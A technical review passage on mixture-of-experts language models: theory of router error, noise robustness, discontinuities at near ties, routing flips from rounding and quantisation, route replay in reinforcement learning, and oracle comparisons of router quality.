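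Audibert (2007), in *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule*, showed that averaging over steps achieves its rate of $(\log M)/n$ only on average over possible training sets. In some cases, the excess risk has a fixed probability of being of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, however large $n$ is. *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation* (2012) describes later methods that reach the faster rate with high probability as well as on average.

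### When the best expert depends on the input

He et al. calculate how much a router can gain over a fixed blend when different experts suit different inputs. They consider two experts, each specialised in one half of the inputs. Each expert adds $\epsilon^2$ to the average squared error if it handles its own half and $\delta^2$ if it handles the other. Top-1 selection with the right boundary has an error of $2\epsilon^2$, whereas every fixed blend has an error of at least $((\delta - \epsilon)/2)^2$ when $\delta > \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$, top-1 selection has an error of 0.02 and every fixed blend has an error of at least 0.20.

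The router first has to learn where the boundary is. He and colleagues analyse a training method that lays out a fine grid of possible routers and weights them by how well they predict. For dense softmax routing with linear scores, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

$$A + M\bar a^2 + \frac{Md}{n}\log(Mdn),$$

where $d$ is the length of the input vector.

The first term, $A$, is the error that would remain with the best router of this kind. The second arises because the experts are still changing while the router learns, and $\bar a^2$ is their average squared distance from the fixed functions they are approaching. The third is the error added by fitting the router, which has about $Md$ parameters. With 8 experts, vectors of length 10 and 100,000 examples, the third term is about 0.013. By the averaging rate, choosing one fixed predictor out of 8 would add an error of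 about 0.00002, which is about 600 times less, though both figures leave out constants.

Top-k selection adds a further term, $(Md/n)\log(1/r)$, to account for unstable boundaries. Here $r$ is the smallest distance allowed between any two of the vectors $\beta_i$ in the experts' linear scores. If two of these vectors nearly coincide, the difference between their scores hardly changes from one input to another, so a small error in the learned numbers can move the boundary a long way. A smaller $r$ permits more kinds of boundary but makes them harder to learn. The effect is modest: lowering $r$ from 0.1 to 0.001 in the example raises the bound on the error from fitting the router by 25%. The proof also assumes that inputs don't cluster along the boundaries.

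#### One strong expert in each region

Suppose flat boundaries divide the inputs into regions and one expert is strong in each. For this case, He and colleagues prove that the expected error of top-1 selection is at most a constant times the sum of the specialists' errors in their own regions and the learning term just described. More data reduces the learning term, provided the experts stabilize.

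Dense softmax also adds error by blurring the boundaries between regions. The proof limits the size of the scores to a multiple of $\log M$, so the weights shift gradually from one expert to another across a strip along each boundary. With $M_0$ regions, this adds an error of at most the order of $M_0/\log M$. Increasing the number of experts from 8 to 896 with the same number of regions divides this bound by only 3.3. Nearly all of the error in the weights lies close to the boundaries.

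This term is an upper limit, and it can overstate the damage because it treats any departure from the ideal weights as harmful. Suppose the experts' outputs and the correct answer all change smoothly with the input. Where the best expert changes from one to another, the two are equally far from the correct answer. If they are on the same side of it, their outputs are identical and the weights don't matter. If they are on opposite sides, an equal blend is exactly right. Blurring does more harm where the correct answer jumps between neighbouring inputs.

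#### Regions where a blend is better

In the opposite case, a fixed blend of two experts has a lower error in a region $r$ than the oracle route. Let $\delta_r$ be the amount by which this advantage lowers the average error over all inputs. The lasting error of top-1 selection mentioned in the previous section, measured against the best two-expert blends, is then at least the sum of the $\delta_r$. If 30% of inputs are like the earlier example with a correct answer of 8, where the right blend removes a squared error of 4, the average squared error of top-1 selection is at least 1.2 higher than that of the best blends.

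Dense softmax and top-k selection with $k \ge 2$ can both form such blends. However, the loss under top-1 selection is permanent only if the experts are fixed. In joint training, one expert could learn to output 8 itself, and the advantage of blending would disappear.

#### Boundaries that the router cannot draw

More data helps little if the router's scores have the wrong form. Linear scores produce flat boundaries, so they can't separate the inside of a circle from the outside. In simulations with curved boundaries, He and colleagues found that a softmax router with linear scores had an average error of 0.230 in its weights after 200 examples and 0.220 after 400. Adding quadratic terms to the scores lowered the error at 400 examples to 0.133. When the boundaries were flat, the linear router did better, with an error of 0.081 against 0.151 for the quadratic router.

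### Sparse experts as a noise filter

Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, give a different argument for sparse selection. In their model, the input features fall into blocks. Each input has a signal in only one block, but every feature carries random noise. They compare a dense linear model, which uses all the features, with a set of linear experts, which each use one block. They give both systems the same total number of parameters and assume the router is nearly perfect.

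In an example with four equally likely blocks of one feature each, the signal has variance 1, the noise has variance 0.25, and the correct answer equals the signal. The best expert multiplies its feature by 0.8. The dense model's best multiplier is 0.5, because each feature contains only noise three-quarters of the time. Under the paper's formulas, the expected squared error is 0.20 for the correctly routed expert and 0.50 for the dense model.

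The advantage can reverse if the noise also misleads the router. Suppose a disturbance twice as large as a normal signal appears in the wrong block, and the router selects that block's expert. The table shows the result for the same example. It also includes a case that the paper doesn't study, soft selection among the same experts, with a weight of 0.7 on the router's first choice and 0.1 on each of the others.

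| System | Error, correctly routed | Error, misrouted |
|---|---|---|
| Hard selection | 0.20 | 3.72 |
| Soft selection | 0.28 | 2.18 |
| Single dense model | 0.50 | 1.50 |

On the disturbed input, all three systems have a larger error than an output of zero, which would have an error of 1. Hard selection has the lowest error when routing is right and the highest when it is wrong. If more than about 5% of inputs were disturbed in this way, soft selection would have a lower average error than hard selection. Above about 12%, the dense model would also have a lower average error than hard selection.

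Sun and colleagues tested the idea by training routed linear classifiers and three kinds of ordinary linear classifier on the internal vectors of T5-small, a small language model. They then added strong noise. The table gives the percentage drop in performance.

| Task | Routed classifiers | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 8.60 | 10.55 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 7.67 | 10.25 |
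| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 7.98 | 9.31 |
| News topics (AG News) | 7.75 | 3.92 |

The routed classifiers held up better on three of the four tasks, but on news topics they did worse than all three ordinary classifiers. A separate test on artificial data varied how much the blocks overlapped. Routed experts were 70.3% accurate with no overlap and 65.7% accurate with the most overlap, compared with 60.6% and 56.6% for a dense classifier. The test used oracle routing, so it doesn't measure the effect of routing mistakes.

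They also compared two image classifiers. On clean images, the sparse model scored 84.8% and the dense one 84.3%. Under the strongest noise, the scores were 59.7% and 46.6%, even though the sparse model used only 37% as many active parameters. But the sparse model received images at 384 pixels and the dense one at 224, and their training recipes differed, so the gap can't be attributed to routing alone. None of these experiments compared hard and soft selection among the same experts, so they support only the use of specialised experts over a single dense model.

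### How trained language models differ

The training method that He and colleagues analyse is a theoretical benchmark, not a proposed replacement for ordinary training. Even with 8 experts and vectors of length 10, the router has 77 free numbers, and trying ten values for each would mean comparing $10^{77}$ routers. The comparison also requires the output of every expert on every example. A sparse language model runs only the selected experts during training, so training provides no direct evidence of how the rejected ones would have done. Its router is also trained alongside the experts, and the pressure to spread work evenly can make its scores less accurate as estimates of expert quality.

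The theories also assume that examples are independent, although neighbouring tokens in a text depend on each other. They treat experts as complete predictors, which experts in hidden layers are not. The feature-noise model allows only one useful expert per token, when many may be useful. The lower bounds for selectors are worst-case results, which show that some difficult set of predictors exists but not that trained experts resemble it.

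The amount of data changes which terms matter. A layer with 896 experts and vectors of 7,168 numbers, the sizes in Kimi K3, has about 6.4 million router parameters. With ten trillion training tokens, the formula for fitting the router gives about 0.00003, which is negligible. If the theory carried over, lasting routing errors in such a model would have to come from other sources, such as the form of the scores or the way the router was trained. A router that chooses among ten whole models may have only 10,000 labelled queries to train on. If it represents each query by 768 numbers, the same formula gives about 14, which guarantees nothing for a score between 0 and 1. A shortage of data could by itself explain many of this router's mistakes.

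## Near ties: how tiny disturbances change the chosen experts and the output

A router will give two experts almost equal scores on some inputs, no matter how much data it learns from. For these inputs, a disturbance as small as a rounding error can change which expert runs.

### The jump when two experts swap

Suppose that top-k selection has one place left, and that experts $a$ and $b$ have equal scores for it. Let $g$ be the gate weight that goes with the place. Equal scores have equal exponentials, so the denominator of the softmax is the same whichever expert gets in, and the other selected experts keep their weights. Swapping $a$ for $b$ therefore changes the layer's output by

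$$g\,\big(f_b(x) - f_a(x)\big).$$

The size of the disturbance doesn't appear in this formula, so at a tie, a change of one billionth in the scores can cause the same jump as a much larger change.

Under top-1, $g$ is 1, so the output jumps by the full difference between the two experts' outputs. In the earlier example, where three experts had outputs of 10, 4 and −6, a tie between the first two could make the output jump from 10 to 4. Under top-2, a tie between the second and third at a score of 1.5 could make it jump from 7.73 to 3.96. That change is 0.378 times the difference of 10 between those experts' outputs. The last expert selected has the smallest of $k$ weights that sum to one, so $g$ can't exceed $1/k$. Under top-8, $g$ is at most 0.125, and it is 0.044 if consecutive scores differ by 0.25.

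Some models need a modified formula. In the Switch Transformer, which keeps the original softmax weight, $g$ is at most 0.5 when two experts tie. In Kimi K3, two tied experts can have different weights because the router uses its corrections to choose experts but not to weight them.

Ties among three or more experts are much rarer than ties between two. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that, among inputs inside a ball of radius $R$, the share within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a tie between $n+1$ experts is at most of order $(\epsilon/R)^n$. They also modelled a disturbance as a random walk and proved that the first tie it reaches almost surely involves only two experts. By their bound, the walk has at least a 32% chance of having already crossed a tie if its standard deviation equals the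 distance to the nearest one, and at least a 5% chance if its standard deviation is half that distance.

They then tested a small image classifier that used 4 of 32 experts per layer, at a point where the jump was large. The difference in output remained as they shrank the disturbance towards zero. It disappeared when they let experts just below the cutoff contribute, with weights that faded smoothly to zero. In a small language model, this smoothing used half an extra expert on average and lowered perplexity from 35.5 to 34.4. Most of the gain came from better training, since perplexity was still 34.6 when they phased out the smoothing and tested ordinary top-2 routing.

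### Soft selection has a slope

Dense soft selection can't jump, but its output can change steeply where the weights shift from one expert to another. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, bounded the slope for softmax routing with linear scores. Let $L_i$ be expert $i$'s Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change with the input. Let $\beta_i$ be the vector in its linear score, as before, and let $\bar\beta = \sum_i g_i \beta_i$. Then

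$$\|\nabla f(x)\| \le \sum_i g_i(x)\,L_i + \Big\|\sum_i g_i(x)\,f_i(x)\,(\beta_i - \bar\beta)\Big\|.$$

The first term comes from the experts' own sensitivity and the second from the changing weights. With two experts, $\beta_1 - \bar\beta = g_2(\beta_1 - \beta_2)$ and $\beta_2 - \bar\beta = -g_1(\beta_1 - \beta_2)$, so the second term is

$$g_1 g_2\,\big\|(f_1 - f_2)(\beta_1 - \beta_2)\big\|.$$

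The product $g_1 g_2$ is largest at equal weights, where it is 1/4. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. The slope is therefore steepest at a tie, and its size there is proportional to how much the experts disagree. If they produce nearly the same output, as seems to be common in the trained image models that Puigcerver and colleagues attacked, the term is small.

At a tie, dividing the scores by a temperature $\tau$ also divides the second term by $\tau$. In the table, two experts have outputs 10 and 4, and a disturbance changes the difference between their scores from 0.01 to −0.01. The last column gives the range of score differences over which both experts have a weight of at least 0.1.

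| Temperature | Change in output | Both experts matter when scores differ by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.77 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 6.00 | 0.0022 |
| Hard selection | 6 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ makes the slope steeper but confines it to a narrower strip of inputs, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the slope becomes a jump. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* describes this limit using the margin $\Delta$ between the two highest scores. With $N$ experts, the total weight outside the top one is at most $(N-1)e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. For 8 experts and a margin of 0.5, this bound is 0.047 at a temperature of 0.1, but at a temperature of 1 it exceeds 1 and gives no information.

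The average difference between soft and hard selection therefore depends on how many inputs have margins comparable to the temperature $\tau$. If the probability of a margin below $t$ is at most a constant times $t^\alpha$, the difference in expected squared error is at most of order $\tau^\alpha$. When $\alpha = 1$, this is the bound mentioned earlier, which is proportional to the temperature. When $\alpha = 1/2$, which allows more near ties, lowering the temperature tenfold reduces the bound only about threefold.

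### How one flip leads to others

Many disturbances start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has no number between 256 and 258, and 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore leaves 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Software often changes the order of additions to suit the number of queries it is processing, so the same input can produce slightly different vectors from one run to the next.

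Suppose such a difference causes a flip in layer 10, which changes the token's vector by $v = g(f_b - f_a)$. Let $c$ be the last expert selected in layer 11 and $d$ the first one rejected. If we ignore the steps between the layers, their score difference, $c$'s score minus $d$'s, changes by $(\beta_c - \beta_d)\cdot v$. If it falls below zero, layer 11 flips too; otherwise, the layer's weights and outputs still change slightly.

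The attention layers spread the change to later tokens, which draw on the vectors of earlier ones. The next-token probabilities computed after the last layer change too. If the model then picks a different token, the rest of the answer may also differ.

### One model in two programs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the selected experts differed when two programs ran the same model. They used SGLang, a text-generation program, to answer 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then ran the text through Megatron, a training program, with the same parameters. In about 10% of cases, a layer's router selected different experts in the two programs, and for 94% of tokens the selection differed in at least one of the 48 layers.

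The programs also gave different probabilities to the answers' tokens. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.001535 for the mixture of experts and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model with no routers. The share of tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two was also about ten times as large for the mixture of experts.

If each of the 48 layers flipped independently with probability 0.1, then $1 - 0.9^{48}$, or 99.4%, of tokens would have at least one flip. The measured share is 94%, so 6% of tokens have no flips, about ten times the expected 0.6%. Differences between layers can't explain this, because unequal flip rates with the same average would leave even fewer tokens without a flip. The flips must be concentrated in some tokens. One flip may cause others, or some tokens may have small margins in many layers. We can't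 tell which from the percentages alone.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 24 layers that select experts. When two programs ran the model, an average of 3.69 layers per position selected different experts. If these differences had occurred independently across layers, about 1.8% of positions would have had none, but the measured share was 8.0%. The researchers also compared the log-probabilities that the two programs gave to the most likely next tokens at 6,000 positions. A log-probability difference of 1 means that the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

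| Layers with different experts | Log-probabilities that differed by more than 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47% |
| 1 | 0.68% |
| 2–3 | 1.11% |
| 4–6 | 1.65% |
| 7 or more | 3.73% |

The standard deviation of the differences rose from 0.240 in the first row to 0.457 in the last. This is an association, because Yu and colleagues observed the flips rather than causing them. A position with unusually large rounding errors would tend to have both more flips and larger changes in probability, even if the flips had no effect. At positions without flips, the standard deviation was still three times the 0.079 of a dense model. Flips at earlier tokens may explain part of that gap, but the data were insufficient to test this, since only 0.25% of tokens followed text with no routing differences.

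*Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (2026) recommends using routing differences to locate a change and an intervention to establish its consequences. Ma and colleagues intervened by forcing Megatron to use the experts SGLang had selected. This reduced the KL divergence to 0.00075 and removed nearly nine-tenths of the excess over the dense model, so most of that excess came from routing.

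### Flips caused by quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, which disturbs the computation more than a change of software does. *What Broke & Why* reports the effect of storing most of Qwen3-30B-A3B's weights in 4 bits while leaving its routers at full precision. In an average layer, 31% of tokens got a different top-ranked expert, and 87% had at least one change among their eight chosen experts. Because the routers were identical, all these changes came from errors in the vectors that reached them. The share of tokens with a new top-ranked expert was between 22% and 40% in every layer and didn't build up towards the final layers.

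A change in the top-ranked expert matters more under top-1 routing than under top-8. If the top two experts have nearly equal scores and swap places, top-8 still runs both, with almost the same weights.

Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, found that a different 4-bit method replaced an average of 0.80 of the eight experts Qwen3-30B-A3B selects per token in each layer. In OLMoE, a smaller open model with 64 experts per layer, it replaced 0.53 of eight, and nearly all of the changes were swaps between the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts. *EAC-MoE* (2025) found that even with 2-bit storage, 95.9% of the displaced experts still ranked in the top 16.

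Quantising only the first 2 of OLMoE's 16 layers caused 55% as much routing change as quantising all of them. Much of the change must therefore have spread to unquantised layers. Keeping OLMoE's routers at full precision reduced the routing change by only a fifth and, despite this reduction, made the model's loss slightly worse.

#### How much of the damage comes from routing

Sakthivel and colleagues ran the full-precision OLMoE with the routes that the 4-bit version had chosen. Its loss rose by 0.0023, only 2.7% of the 0.0866 increase in the 4-bit model. Swapping the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts did little harm, which suggests they were largely redundant.

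In *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, Gu (2026) simulated 4-bit storage of the data that OLMoE keeps about earlier tokens, then forced the quantised model to use its original routes. This removed about 31% of the damage from quantisation. Tokens whose routes had changed in earlier layers but not in the layer nearest the output accounted for 55% of the routing damage.

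The direction of the test explains part of the difference between these results. In one of Gu's runs, routing flips did more harm when the rest of the computation was also inaccurate. Restoring the original routes in the quantised model lowered the loss by 0.0175, while imposing the quantised model's routes on the original model raised it by only 0.0092.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) counts how often compression changes the token a model picks, and how many of those changes disappear when the compressed model uses the original routes and gate weights.

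| Source | What lost precision | Damage measured | Share due to routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakthivel and colleagues | Weights, 4 bits | Loss | 2.7% |
| Gu | Expert weights, 3 or 4 bits | Loss | At least 12% |
| Gu | Data about earlier tokens, 4 bits | Loss | 31% |
| *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* | Weights, 4 bits | Changed tokens | 7–15% |
| *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* | Weights, 8 bits | Changed tokens | 48–66% |

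The larger share at 8 bits fits the tie formula. More precise storage reduces the ordinary error and makes flips rarer, but each flip still causes a full-sized jump. Some of the 8-bit flips may also come from exact ties, because the routers round their scores to 16 bits.

Many flips improve the output. In a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gu found that harmful routing changes added 0.204 to the average loss and helpful ones removed 0.182. In OLMoE, the margin predicted fairly well whether a flip would occur, scoring 0.772 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.490 for predicting whether a flip would do harm. A system can therefore use the margin to find near ties, but not to decide which flips to reverse.

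### Why flips disrupt reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model answers problems, a checker grades the answers, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the better answers. Developers usually generate answers with one program and compute the updates with another. If a token used expert $a$ during generation but the training program sends it to $b$, the update changes $b$, which didn't process that token during generation, and $a$ gets no update from it. Even if flips help as often as they harm, they make the two programs' computations differ, and the update relies on those computations matching.

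The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability in the training program to its probability when it was generated. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split this ratio into two factors. With $\mu$ for the generating program, $\pi$ for the training program, and "old" and "new" for the parameters before and after an update,

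$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

The first factor measures the mismatch between programs, and the second measures staleness, or how much the model has changed since it wrote the answer. Flips can affect both factors. For a whole answer, the exact correction is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Common training methods replace this product with a sum, which is accurate only if the ratios are close to 1.

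#### Replaying the recorded routes

Ma and colleagues proposed recording which experts each token used during generation and making the training program use the same ones. If $I_i$ is 1 for a recorded expert and 0 for any other, the weights in training are

$$g_i = \frac{I_i\,e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{s_j}},$$

where the scores $s_i$ come from the training program. The recorded choice fixes the set of experts, but the router can still learn through the weights. Replay made training about 3% slower.

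The table compares runs of GRPO, a common method that grades each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. Each score is the best that the run reached, and in the first three rows it is an average over four mathematics tests.

| Model and task | Score without replay | Crash step | Score with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 updates per batch | 48.8 | 120 | 68.1 |
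| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1 update per batch | 62.2 | 60 | 71.8 |
| Base Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1 update per batch | 61.7 | 105 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software engineering | 31.8 | 90 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 23.6 | 100 | 26.4 |

None of the runs with replay crashed. In the run that crashed at step 60, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. With replay, the share stayed below 0.01%. Truncated importance sampling, which corrects the probability ratios and caps them at 2, worked less reliably. It delayed the crash of the fine-tuned model with one update per batch from step 60 to step 105. It prevented the base model's crash, and that model scored 69.2, close to the 70.7 it scored with replay.

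#### When replay helps

Replay also has the drawback of training the model with old routes, while the finished model will choose its own. Zheng and colleagues found no benefit from replay when they made one update per batch, although it reduced the mismatch. Without the ratio correction, training collapsed quickly even with replay. With several updates per batch, however, stable training required both replay and a limit on the size of updates.

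They compared replaying the routes recorded during generation with replaying routes that the training program had computed before the first update. Replaying the training program's routes was better with two updates per batch, but it became unstable with four or eight, and replaying the recorded routes was then better. They suggested that their result for one update differed from that of Ma and colleagues because the earlier runs had at most 180 steps and their own runs generated answers with 8-bit numbers, which increased the mismatch.

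Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also generated answers in 8 bits and found a similar pattern in *Router Drift Control*. With one update per batch, GRPO scored 77.7 on the AIME 2024 mathematics test without replay and 74.9 with it. With sixteen updates, it scored 53.4 without replay and 61.0 with it. In the *Relax* (2026) tests, replay reduced the mismatch in token probabilities by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but rewards over training were the same with and without it. Replay therefore seems most useful when answers are stale, and reducing the mismatch doesn't guarantee better training.

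#### Alternatives from 2026

Jin and colleagues let the training program choose its own routes and discard the answers whose routes changed most. For each answer, they calculate how often each program used each expert, take half the sum of the absolute differences between the programs in each layer, and average over the layers. They drop the 8% of answers with the highest scores, comparing only answers of similar length. The score can miss some flips because the totals stay the same if one token switches from $a$ to $b$ and another from $b$ to $a$.

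They tested this filter in a system that generates answers while it updates the model, which means many answers come from older versions of the model. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 100 steps. The table gives the average of the best scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests.

| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.1 |
| GRPO with truncated importance sampling | 59.9 |
| GRPO with replay | 60.9 |
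| GRPO with truncated importance sampling and the filter | 65.4 |

The comparison with replay isn't quite even, because only the filter was combined with importance sampling. On a set of logic puzzles, the filter with importance sampling scored 53.0, slightly below replay's 53.9.

Another weakness of replay is that fixed old routes can keep an update from reaching experts that the updated router would select. According to Jin and colleagues, *PR2* (2026) addresses this by predicting the new routes and replaying those.

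Yu and colleagues change the cap on the probability ratio, not the routes. If the training program gives a token probability $p$, they cap its ratio at $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda = 1$, the cap is 1.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and 1.01 for one with probability 0.99. The cap is lower for more probable tokens because the same disturbance normally changes their ratios less. The method had the highest average score of those tested on three mixture-of-experts models.

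Replay has nevertheless become a feature of production training software. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system that records routes across whole conversations, and notes that replaying the records adds little overhead but moving them between programs adds a lot.

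## How well trained routers choose, and how much their mistakes matter

A router that makes the same choice every time may still be making a poor one. To find out, researchers have to run the experts it didn't choose and compare the results.

### Alternative routes for the same token

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, made this comparison in four open models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE. They had each model solve hard mathematics problems and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. At each token, they replaced the experts chosen in one layer with another set of the same size, recomputed the gate weights and ran the rest of the model as usual. They then recorded the probability the model gave to the solution's next token.

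They tried 32 alternative routes per token. To produce each one, they took the 32 experts with the highest scores, added Gumbel noise to the scores and kept the top k. This is equivalent to drawing experts one at a time with probabilities proportional to $e^{s_i}$, so the alternatives favoured experts that the router already rated highly.

The table gives the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. It groups tokens by the average probability that the alternative routes gave to the next token.

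| | Confident (above 90%) | Ambiguous (50–90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the router's route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best of the 33 routes | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Router's route was the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

If the ranking were random, the router's route would be the best of 33 about 3% of the time and in the top ten 30.3% of the time. On fragile tokens it was usually a middling choice, ranking first much less often than chance but in the top ten slightly more often, at 36.7%. Averaged over all tokens, the gap was 3.1 points. Ambiguous tokens have a smaller gap than fragile tokens but are twice as common, so they contributed 1.6 of these points and fragile tokens 1.4.

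The gap on fragile tokens was smaller in earlier layers, at 11.4 points in the first and 12.8 in a middle one. Yoon and colleagues point out that no later router can correct a mistake in the last layer. In the last layers of the other models, the gap was 11.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 20.8 for OLMoE and 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. OLMoE's router found the best route 6.4% of the time, twice the chance rate, and a top-ten route 59% of the time, so it doesn't fit Yoon and colleagues' description of the routers as uninformative on fragile tokens.

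### What training doesn't tell the router

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to the way routers learn. Let $T$ be the set of selected experts, $g_i$ their renormalised gate weights and $h = \sum_{i \in T} g_i f_i$ the layer's blended output. Raising the score of a selected expert $j$ increases its weight and reduces the others':

$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial s_j} = g_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - g_j),$$

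where $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same expert and 0 otherwise. If we multiply by each $f_i$ and add up, the blend changes at the rate $g_j(f_j - h)$. The chain rule then gives the effect on the loss $\ell$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\nabla_h \ell \cdot (f_j - h) & \text{if } j \in T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A selected expert's score rises if moving the blend towards that expert's output would reduce the loss. A rejected expert's score gets no gradient, because the model never computed that expert's output.

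In the earlier example, three experts had outputs 10, 4 and −6, and top-2 selection blended the first two to get 7.73. If the correct answer is −6 and the loss is the squared error, the gradient is 38.8 for the first score and −38.8 for the second, so training shifts weight from the first expert to the second. The third expert's output is exactly right, but its score doesn't change. It could still be selected later if another expert's score fell far enough, but that would not depend on how good its output was.

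In models that keep the original softmax weights, such as the Switch Transformer, a rejected expert's score gets a gradient through the softmax denominator, but that gradient doesn't depend on the expert's output.

Load-balancing losses, which spread work among the experts, don't supply the missing information either. The common version from the Switch Transformer is

$$\lambda N \sum_i u_i\,\bar p_i,$$

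where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the loss, $N$ is the number of experts, $u_i$ is the share of selections that went to expert $i$, and $\bar p_i$ is that expert's average softmax weight over a batch of $B$ tokens. For one token with softmax weights $p_i$, its gradient is

$$\frac{\lambda N}{B}\,p_j\Big(u_j - \sum_i p_i u_i\Big).$$

This lowers the score of an expert that is busier than the weighted average and raises the score of one that is less busy. It doesn't depend on the experts' outputs or the prediction loss, so load balancing can make a neglected expert run more often but doesn't indicate which tokens that expert would help. The same is true of score corrections based on how busy each expert is.

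Early choices also tend to persist. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tracked the top-ranked expert for a fixed set of tokens in small models. A tenth of the way through training, 60% of tokens kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, and by the end over 95% did.

The derivation proves that training lacks this information, but not that the lack causes the gap on fragile tokens. Some of those tokens may be hard to predict whatever the route. Training a model to compare alternative routes from the start would test the cause directly. Yoon and colleagues propose such training but did not try it.

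### Retraining the last router

Expert Preference Optimization trains only the last router, to test whether it can learn to choose better experts while the rest of the model stays fixed. The method selects tokens to which the model gives a probability below about 90%. For each, it samples alternative routes and finds the one with the lowest loss. If that route beats the current one, training raises the scores of the experts found only in the better route and lowers the scores of those found only in the current route. Larger improvements get more weight. The update used about 2,200 correct solutions per model and changed less than 0.001% of the model's parameters.

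On 90 competition problems, the updated versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B were slightly more likely than the originals to produce at least one correct answer in a given number of attempts. The 95% intervals for the updated and original models were separate for only some numbers of attempts. These intervals account for randomness in the 160 answers per problem, but not for the choice of problems or randomness in training. Yoon and colleagues present the result as an existence check, not as a way to improve models. Because they compared the updated models only with the originals, some of the gain could come from additional training on correct mathematics.

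The routing gap didn't shrink with the new router. On the original Qwen3 solutions, the gap on fragile tokens was 19.2 points with the old router and 21.9 with the new one. On solutions that the updated model wrote, it was 20.5. The sets of fragile tokens differ slightly because the alternatives came from different routers, but the average gap over all tokens also stayed at about 4 points. The new router found the best route for fragile tokens 1.9% of the time, up from 0.6% but still below chance.

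### Accuracy with oracle gate weights

In *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) measured the gap in test accuracy. Their oracle uses the gate weights that minimise the loss on the correct answer to each question. They compared this oracle with three methods that retrain the routers but keep the experts fixed. The table gives average accuracy over eight tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

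| Model | Original | Ordinary router training | Training on oracle weights | Routing Manifold Alignment | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 66.6 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 74.7 | 80.0 |
| OLMoE | 67.6 | 71.6 | 74.8 | 76.2 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.0 | 75.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 83.8 |

The gap to the oracle averaged 9.8 to 13.5 points, which the paper describes as 10 to 20%. On individual tests, the gap ranged from 7.5 to 23.5 points.

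Routing Manifold Alignment rests on the idea that similar questions should use similar experts. For each training question, it finds the three most similar questions that the model answered correctly. It then adds a penalty to the usual loss,

$$\lambda \sum_j W_{ij}\,\|r_i - r_j\|^2,$$

where $r_i$ contains the gate weights for question $i$, $W_{ij}$ is larger for more similar questions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method changes only the routers in the last five layers. It recovered between 56% and 64% of the gap, but ordinary training of the routers on the same data accounted for a third to a half of that gain. The similarity of the questions mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues used randomly chosen questions instead of similar ones, OLMoE's average was 67.8, almost the same as the original model's.

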